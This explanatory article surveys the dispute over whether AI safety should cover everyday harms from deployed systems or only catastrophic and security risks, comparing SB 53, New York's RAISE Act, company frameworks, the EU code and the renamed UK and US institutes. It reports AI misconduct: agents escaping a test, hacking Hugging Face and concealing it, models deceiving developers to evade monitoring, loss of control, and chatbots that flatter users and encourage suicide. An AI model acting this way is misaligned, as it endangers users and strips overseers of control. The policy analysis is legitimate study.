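# Should AI safety cover present-day harms from deployed systems as well as catastrophic security risks?

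## What "safety", "security" and "present-day harm" mean in this dispute

AI safety is a field of research, and since 2023 also a branch of government policy, that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Most people who work in it would accept that description, but they disagree about which harms count. On the narrow reading, safety work should concentrate on catastrophes and threats to security, such as engineered viruses, major cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. On the wide reading, it should also cover the harm that systems in everyday use already do to people, even when each case is small.

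In the autumn of 2026, British legislators were caught between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing present harm, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to make the country a leader in AI safety. Pressure had grown for a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about extinction, and news outlets had reported that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Breese also cited more ordinary harms, including effects on users' mental health. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A few days later, Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library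 briefing, told members of Parliament that AI safety was still an emerging concept, and that experts disagreed about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

### Harm, risk, safety and security

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a paper introducing the first international meeting on the subject, describes harm very broadly. Harm may be deliberate or accidental, it may be physical, psychological or economic, and it may affect one person, a group, a nation or the whole world. Present-day harm is the part of this that deployed systems already cause or contribute to. A deployed system is one in real use by the public, a company or a government, rather than one still being developed or tested. The usual examples of present-day harm are wrongful automated decisions, sexual deepfakes and worsened mental illness.

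Risk concerns harm that may or may not happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Taken literally, this definition favours neither side. If one multiplies the two, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths counts the same as one certain death.

Engineers usually treat harm caused by an adversary as a security problem and other harm as a safety problem. For example, brakes failing in the rain is a safety problem, while somebody cutting them is a security problem. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) find the same distinction in aviation, power grids and nuclear energy, where negotiators dealt with accidents and malicious actors separately. For AI, they take safety to mean preventing harm a system might do to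 the world around it, and security to mean protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders.

The distinction between safety and security matters because accidental and deliberate harms call for different tools. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal that static has garbled it. But someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Qi and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker can trigger, every time, a fault that would occur by chance once in a million times. The labels also affect funding. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency,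 funded that research separately.

People use "safety" and "security" in different ways. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, and secure if it can withstand technical interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of its code. Under these definitions, if a terrorist gets a chatbot's help in making a virus without tampering with it, that is a failure of *safety*. In policy circles, the same case is a standard example of a *security* risk, meaning one that involves an adversary or threatens the state or critical systems. "Security" can therefore mean protecting the AI from attackers or protecting the country from attackers who have AI, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

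Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, warns that this blurs the line between extreme risks and a much broader range of concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to politically sensitive content. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) shows how broad the word can be. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued AI safety standards that list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. This is a problem for anyone who wants a wide definition of safety, because they have to say what counts as harm,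 and harm to whom.

### Time, size and cause

People on both sides tend to conflate three separate questions: whether the harm occurs now or later, how many people it affects, from one to millions, and whether it arises from an attack, a malfunction, or ordinary use of a system that works as designed.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers who sorted AI issues into "near-term" and "long-term" were grouping together four different things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Even a system already in use could do most of its harm in the future, for example if an algorithm entrenches an inequality that lasts for generations.

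Mixing up the dimensions also leads people to rebut claims that the other side didn't make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about how much harm superhuman AI could do. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, responded with survey evidence that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life or property, and lawmakers often set a numerical threshold for it per incident. Counting per incident leaves out accumulation, the build-up of harm from many events that may each be minor. Compounding is accumulation in which existing harm causes further harm, so the total grows faster than it would from new cases alone. For example, a false accusation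 could put a family into debt, and the debt could then count against the family in its next assessment.

Prunkl and Whittlestone's list omits the cause of a harm, which is now an important distinction in the dispute. The British government's AI institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, and the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes the institute's new focus as harms with a clear perpetrator, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

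"Catastrophic", "security" and "future" describe different sets of risks. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI, according to Bengio and colleagues, so security risks do not all lie in the future. Loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it, could be as catastrophic as any other risk in this dispute, and it does not require an adversary. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, alongside chatbots that give misleading advice. Breese's examples of harm that AI has already done include a false intelligence report, a failure of a system in use that could have escalated into warfare.

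### Four hard cases

A swindler who uses a chatbot to write convincing messages to pensioners falls within the renamed UK institute's focus, because there is a clear perpetrator. Yet each loss may be modest, and the system's security is intact by Lin and colleagues' definition, because nobody has attacked the AI. Anyone who defends the narrow scope purely as a focus on catastrophe has to explain why it includes fraud.

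Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal user. This is not a security matter under any of the definitions above, because there is one victim and no adversary. It is also unclear whether this is a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, and a chatbot that flatters and agrees may be doing roughly what its training rewarded.

If a welfare office's software wrongly refuses a valid claim, the harm is present and small, and it involves no attacker. The software may be a simple scoring program unrelated to frontier models. The harm grows when such errors are repeated. Brauner and Chan recall in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the Dutch tax administration, relying on AI risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

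The last case is an AI agent that breaks into a government website while its developer is testing it. The website's owner would see an attack, while the developer would see a malfunction. A rule that covered only deployed systems would not cover the harm, because the agent was still being tested. Rough describes a similar incident in the summer of 2026, when agents running on an OpenAI model escaped an internal test, hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done.

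A definition of AI safety based on the cause of harm includes the fraud but not the welfare claim. Defining it by the size of the harm excludes both, unless the victims are counted together. The agent is included mainly because of what a more capable one might do later.

### How the two camps formed

The narrow and wide readings grew out of separate research communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people as a threat to human existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned such worries into a technical agenda that included unwanted side effects and systems that exploit flaws in their stated goals. AI ethics came from critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and its researchers concentrated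 on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. When a system fails, a safety researcher often looks for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher sees a social system that has encoded and spread an old inequality.

Roytburg and Miller also measured the divide between safety and ethics research. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between camps. But just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both camps, so the two seem less separate than the 83% figure suggests.

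The disagreement became public in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, urging laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter warned of an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators can understand or reliably control (Murray, 2023). It cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's writers objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from people and companies that deploy automated systems. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's writers, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI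 experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic. They thought "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed these recommendations. In VentureBeat's *Open letter calling for AI pause shines light on fierce debate*, Emily Bender names concentration of power, oppression, and damage to the information and natural environments as the risks, which she says were never about AI being too powerful.

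A second, one-sentence statement followed on 30 May, putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Brauner and Chan, who helped draft the statement and collect signatures, report that the most common objection they heard was that the statement distracted from present harms. The argument was still going three years later, when *Measuring the Machine* (2026) compared it to an ouroboros, the snake that eats its own tail.

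The British government tried to accommodate both camps. Its October 2023 summit paper defined AI safety as the prevention and mitigation of harms of every kind, but limited the summit to misuse and loss of control. Officials wrote that they were not minimising misinformation, bias or mass automation, which they thought existing international and domestic processes could handle best. On 2 November, as the summit closed, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised a body that would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

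The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early testing: capabilities that malicious actors could use, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included psychological effects, privacy and systemic discrimination. Officials thought harms from current systems would probably increase as AI spread through society. They also mentioned chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions, so the case of the suicidal user was within the institute's scope from the start.

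### The narrow scope and the wide scope

Supporters of the narrow scope hold that AI safety work, and the institutions that do it, should concentrate on catastrophic and security risks. They can accept that biased or manipulative systems hurt people, but they argue that the worst outcomes would affect far more people and might be irreversible, so somebody has to prepare before they happen. They can add, as the summit's organisers did, that other bodies already deal with everyday harms and that a group with a short agenda gets more done. Some also object that a call for justice or inclusivity may be right but too vague to give an engineer anything definite to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

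On the wide scope, AI safety covers harm of any size. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *What Is AI Safety?*. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. One of their reasons is that different harms can have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it was trained on. Another is that a field which ranks projects by the harm they prevent should prevent more harm than one which rules some projects out in advance. Their definition leaves out most work on legitimate power, and on justice for people AI has already harmed, because that work mostly has other aims. They reply to the worry that catastrophic risks would suffer by saying that work on them would lose only its *automatic* priority and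 would still come first if it had more merit, which they doubt. This reply depends on someone being able to compare a project on engineered pandemics with one on welfare software, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that comparison.

Many people hold a mixture of these views. Brauner and Chan think extinction is a serious risk and also want independent audits and meaningful human oversight of AI decisions now, because they trace both kinds of harm to the same causes: nobody knows how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and competition pushes companies to release them anyway. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, defended the pause letter against Bender's criticism, but he did not agree with everything in the letter and still called himself a sceptic. The Center for AI Policy objects to a focus on misuse alone, which it compares to worrying about who the pilot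 is while ignoring the safety of the aeroplane, but it treats the merit of preventing bias as open to debate.

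## Where laws and company policies set the threshold for catastrophe

Disagreements about the scope of AI safety have practical effects when lawmakers have to define terms. SB 53, a California law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" and bars retaliation against employees who report such a risk. Because of how the law defines that term, it probably would not protect an employee who reported that a chatbot was encouraging users to kill themselves.

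### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

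- (A) It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- (B) It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft includes obtaining property by false pretences.
- (C) It evades the control of its developer or user.

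The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from combinations of software in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A frontier model here means one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), states that "such harm must arise from a single incident", and applies this to both deaths and property damage. But in the bill, the words "arising from a single incident" come directly after the property damage, so one could read them as limiting only the damage. On that reading, 60 deaths spread over a year would at least meet the numerical test.

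SB 53 sets a lower threshold for what it calls a critical safety incident, which a developer must report to the state within 15 days. One death or injury is enough if it results from loss of control over the model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The developer must also report if the model deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. For other causes of harm, the law keeps the requirement of 50 victims.

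New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a different threshold of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the reference to a single incident among the revisions. The amendment therefore roughly halved the number of victims needed for an event to count as a catastrophe, but made it harder to combine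 victims from separate events.

### The federal bill that Anthropic drafted

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if there is a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Politico's summary, quoted in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), gives the same three causes. If that summary is complete, the draft would not cover a chemical attack, which California's law covers.

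The numbers match California's, but California uses them to define which risks a developer must assess and write about, while the draft allows a model to be blocked only if its risk is above the threshold. That may be why the draft requires the risk to be "imminent" rather than merely "material". Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode adds that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

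Other critics complained that the bill would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). That complaint could apply to any numerical threshold, including California's existing one. The draft's list of three causes matters more for the dispute about scope. If a chatbot contributed to a thousand suicides, the draft would give the government no power to block it, because none of those causes would apply. Anthropic has promised to revise the wording on pre-emption (federal law overriding state laws), and the draft already leaves state laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

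### What the companies track

Some companies wrote policies on catastrophic risk before the states passed laws. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. The companies' policies mostly describe what a model is able to do rather than events. For example, a developer tests whether a model could guide a novice through making a virus, and adds safeguards if it could.

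OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set five tests for which risks the company should track. A risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Severe" meant thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Net new" meant that people could not already bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, without frontier AI. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It stopped tracking persuasion and left that to its usage policies and its rules on how models should behave. OpenAI revised its safety rules between August and November 2026, so the five tests may not be its current policy.

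A sensible argument for the "instantaneous or irremediable" test is that a company can watch for slow, reversible harms after release and correct them, but would have no such chance with a pandemic. The argument assumes that somebody is watching and that the correction reaches people in time. A suicide after months of conversation develops slowly but is irremediable, so it would meet this test. It would still fail the severity test, since even 60 deaths are far short of thousands.

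Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used similar figures. It gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, and covered only devastation directly caused by an AI model. The 2024 and 2025 versions set thresholds for a model's ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for its ability to automate AI research.

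The laws therefore use a much lower number than the companies did. Researchers sometimes set the threshold far higher than either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. The phrase "catastrophic risk" may therefore refer to about 50 people in a statute, several thousand in a company policy, and 800 million in a research paper.

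Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI on persuasion. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The addition concerns models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. This covers a propaganda campaign during an election crisis, but not obviously a chatbot that worsens its users' delusions, because nobody is misusing the chatbot and the harm may never reach a severe scale.

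### Definitions without a body count

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets no minimum number of deaths. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four "systemic risks": weapons of the kinds on California's list, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

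Signatories must also look for further systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This could cover bias and wrongful decisions, but only in limited cases, because a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that companies build on a model. One unfair decision by a welfare office would not qualify. In judging whether a risk is systemic, signatories should consider three factors that are absent from SB 53's definition: whether the harm compounds, whether it is hard to reverse, and whether a few people or events could cause a disproportionately large impact.

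The EU code also asks for reports about much smaller events. A signatory has 10 days to report that its model contributed to a death, and 15 days to report that it contributed to serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. The EU and California also differ in which models they cover. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that, by default, the EU treats a model as posing systemic risk if its training used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. European regulators may also consider a model's reach, such as whether at least 10,000 businesses have registered to use it.

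*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of AI safety risks for India, starts from everyday failures. It defines a safety risk as a hazard that emerges from a design flaw and makes a system deviate from its intended function. Under its suggested test, something is a safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it. Bias and exclusion caused by skewed training data are standard examples. The Indian cases include caste bias and errors in deciding who gets vital welfare benefits, and the first version of the taxonomy covers education and lending.

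ASTRA excludes autonomous weapons that work as their makers intended, because their design has not failed. It also excludes broad social changes such as labour market disruption, loss of cognitive skills and digital addiction. Aggarwal and colleagues call these "some of the most existential threats posed by AI" but think technical revision alone cannot solve them. Their definition of a safety risk does not mention human extinction. This nearly reverses SB 53, since ASTRA treats bias as a central case and places the largest threats outside its scope. The reversal is incomplete, however. Aggarwal and colleagues count malicious deepfakes as a safety risk because better safeguards could have stopped the user. By the same reasoning, ASTRA would have to include a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a virus, and probably also a model that escapes its developer, if better training might have prevented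 the escape.

### Four cases

These four invented cases show how the definitions work. In the first, an attacker uses expert help from a frontier model to make a pathogen and releases it, killing 60 people. In the second, 60 people kill themselves over a year, each after long conversations with the same chatbot. In the third, criminals use a frontier model to defraud 400,000 people of $1.2 billion, an average of $3,000 each. In the fourth, a government's software wrongly cuts off 100,000 people's benefits.

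| Definition | Attack that kills 60 | 60 suicides in a year | $1.2 billion fraud | 100,000 wrongly cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | In: more than 50 deaths, single incident, weapon clause (A) | Out: separate incidents, and no conduct on the list | Out if people supervise it, under clause (B); arguable if an agent acts alone | Out: no conduct on the list |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | In if imminent: biological weapon | Out: none of the three causes | Out, unless it involves a cyberattack | Out: none of the three causes |
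| OpenAI, April 2025 | In as an ability (biological weapons), though 60 deaths are not "severe" | Out: not "severe" | Out: not "severe" | Out: not "severe" |
| Anthropic, 2025 | In as an ability (weapons) | Out: no matching threshold | Out: no matching threshold | Out: no matching threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | In as an ability (weapons) | Out: manipulation requires misuse | Arguable: manipulation, if the scale is "severe" | Out: no matching ability |
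| EU code | In: specified weapons risk | Arguable: risk to public health | Arguable: harmful manipulation of a large population | Arguable: fundamental rights, if a general-purpose model is responsible |
| ASTRA | In: weak safeguards | In: a new version could reduce the harm | In: weak safeguards | In: exclusion through a design flaw |

The attack is in every row, but only because the weapon is biological. If the attacker had used a chatbot's advice to build an ordinary bomb, SB 53's clause (A) would not apply, and the other two clauses probably would not either. Suppose instead that a gang used a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers and directed every step itself. Sixty patients might die in a single incident, but clause (B) requires that the model act without meaningful human supervision. The definition therefore seems to miss hacking that people direct, even though the law's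 findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that prompted it.

The suicides fall outside SB 53's definition for two reasons. They are 60 incidents rather than one, and the law's list of conduct does not include encouraging suicide, which California treats as a crime separate from murder and assault. A lawyer might argue that a chatbot that breaks its developer's rules about suicidal users has "evaded control" under clause (C), since the law does not define that phrase. But the suicides would still not meet the single-incident requirement, at least as the committee's analysts read it.

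The fraud comes closest to being covered by SB 53. Its losses exceed $1 billion, the law's definition of property includes intangible things, and clause (B) names theft by false pretences. If human swindlers use the model as a writing tool, the case is excluded because they are supervising it. If an AI agent runs the whole scheme alone, coverage depends on whether the 400,000 thefts count as one incident. SB 53 does not define "incident", so a court might well treat a single campaign as one.

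The benefits software would not have done anything on the list even if each person lost $12,000, for a total of $1.2 billion, and one faulty update cut everyone off on the same night. It also might not be a frontier model. In Europe, a different part of the AI Act covers this kind of software directly, by classing AI that decides who is eligible for essential public benefits as high-risk.

Critics of the narrow scope often object to the high number of victims required or to the single-incident rule. These cases suggest that the list of covered conduct matters more. If California deleted only the words "from a single incident", the law would clearly cover the fraud by an AI agent, but it still wouldn't cover the suicides or the lost benefits.

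### Why the drafters chose these words

California's analysts explained the list in terms of *marginal* risk, meaning risk beyond what society is used to from earlier technology such as search engines. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a working group after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the group recommended that lawmakers concentrate on this kind of risk. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, everything on the list used to require expert knowledge. For example, a search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can pull that information together and guide the person through making one.

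This is a fair reason to leave out the benefits case, since governments were making such mistakes with simple scoring programs long before frontier models. It is a weaker reason to leave out the suicides, because a search engine does not talk to a lonely person every night for months, remember what they said and agree with them. The committee's own analysis describes people forming intimate bonds with chatbots that flatter them to keep them engaged. This harm seems to belong on a list of what frontier models can do that earlier technology could not, as much as extortion does.

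Another reason is clarity, since developers need to know what to report, and a state that wants to fine them has to prove that they should have reported it. Critics of New York's original bill complained that its definition of a safety incident was so broad and unclear that companies would report too much and lose sight of the serious cases. Counting the victims of one attack is fairly easy, but with 60 suicides, someone would have to establish what the chatbot contributed to each death, alongside illness, family trouble and other causes. The EU code shows that a duty to report a single death can at least be written, though companies still have to judge whether their model contributed.

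The drafters also wanted to limit the burden on companies, and some of the limits were concessions to opponents. According to the committee, lawmakers responded to objections to SB 53 by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowing several definitions. Anthropic praised the exemptions for startups and smaller companies, which it thought were less likely to build powerful models. The final wording therefore reflects partly the marginal-risk principle and partly bargaining.

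Supporters of a narrow definition can also argue that leaving a harm out of one law does not make it legal. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that the RAISE Act is unusual in targeting catastrophe. ZwillGen (2025) describes other state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. The RAISE Act leaves all duties and remedies under other laws in place. On this view, criticizing SB 53 for omitting suicide is like criticizing a law on dam failures for omitting swimming accidents.

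The comparison with dams works only if other laws cover the rest, and a definition like SB 53's excludes dispersed and gradual harm. The committee's analysts knew that this left out harms with better evidence. They wrote that deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and the displacement of workers had already had real-world impacts, while scientists were still debating loss of control and widespread harm by malicious actors. SB 53 deals mainly with the harms still under debate. The analysts justified this by arguing that if lawmakers wait for firm evidence of a sudden danger, it may be too late to act.

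Newsom had made a similar criticism when he vetoed SB 1047. He objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and he worried that a law covering only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires much less of developers but also leaves out those factors.

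The definition also affects what the state will find out. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, which would probably not include sixty suicides, or even six hundred. Another department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, partly because more efficient training may let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. It does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's office has a wider remit. Its annual reports, which start in 2028, must include any changes it recommends to the RAISE Act, and it could recommend changing what counts as a catastrophe.

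## How the British and American institutes came to concentrate on security

A government can change the scope of AI safety without passing a law by telling its own researchers what to study. Britain did this in February 2025 and the United States in June, and each government removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. The British institute has still kept much of its research on how chatbots affect their users, but the American institute's listed duties include no comparable task.

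### The British institute's first remit

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled them saying that AI was advancing faster and faster, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security.

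The remit that followed in November 2023 was wide. UK government officials named societal impacts as one of four areas for early testing and wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope". They thought the institute might study systems after release, using incident reports and data on how people used them. It might also look for bias in training data, or help set up a process for the public to report harm from deployed systems. Officials hedged nearly all of this with "may" or "could". They were firmer that the institute would not regulate anyone or decide which models companies could release.

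### Taking bias out of the remit

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the closing declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave examples of the risks the institute would now concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, for example on ways to stop abusers from generating images of child sexual abuse.

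The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The 2023 list of testing priorities had included bias but not freedom of speech, so this removed only bias.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most important to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that the decision matched what the public expected of such a body. He said his department was addressing bias in other ways, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new methods of reducing discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which involves checking that organisations are adopting AI safely.

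The organisers of the 2023 summit had defended a similar division of labour. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, defended it more fully in October 2025, in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). She said existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, under rules such as data protection and equality law. This seems reasonable for a welfare office's software, since a regulator can examine that office's decisions. It is less convincing when bias comes from a frontier model that thousands of organisations use, because each regulator would see only the cases in its own sector. Kyle did not suggest in his letter that anyone else would test the model for bias before its release.

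Kyle did keep loss of control, a risk that involves no adversary, so the institute's remit is wider than its new name suggests. He told Onwurah that harm might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this.

The institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle similarly promised that its work "won't change". Hogarth's statement is wrong about the institute's original remit but close to right about what it had published. The institute lists 25 posts from before the renaming, and none of them mentions bias in its title or summary. One reported a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like, and another invited applications for grants on "systemic" safety. Most of the others were about partnerships, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and methods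 of testing. Kyle mostly withdrew a plan that the institute had barely started to carry out.

In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan for a range of harms they had promised to tackle through the government's own institute. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the agency's change of focus "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

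Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was worried about the quality of the security work. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that the British institute might examine the use of frontier models in defence, where adversaries could exploit their flaws or extract sensitive training data, but feared that officials might also apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" under the banner of security and so approve systems that were not ready. Khlaaf wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The press release about the new name partly supports this worry, because it also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore using AI in public services. Even someone who accepts the narrow scope could share this objection.

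### The American centre

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been imposed under the guise of national security, and promised that they would no longer limit innovators.

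CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. The tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI also compares American systems with those of adversaries, and checks adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden means of access) and foreign influence. Some of its duties are closer to trade promotion. It is industry's main point of contact in the federal government, and it represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

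The word "demonstrable" suggests a preference for evidence over speculation. On its own, that preference would favour present-day harms, which California's legislative analysts thought better established than loss of control. But a wrongful benefits decision falls outside CAISI's tests because those tests are limited to national security. The word may do more to exclude loss of control, which Lutnick did not mention, although Kyle had told his own institute's overseers in Parliament that it mattered. CAISI could still study loss of control, since Lutnick gave his three risks only as examples.

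### The executive order of June 2026

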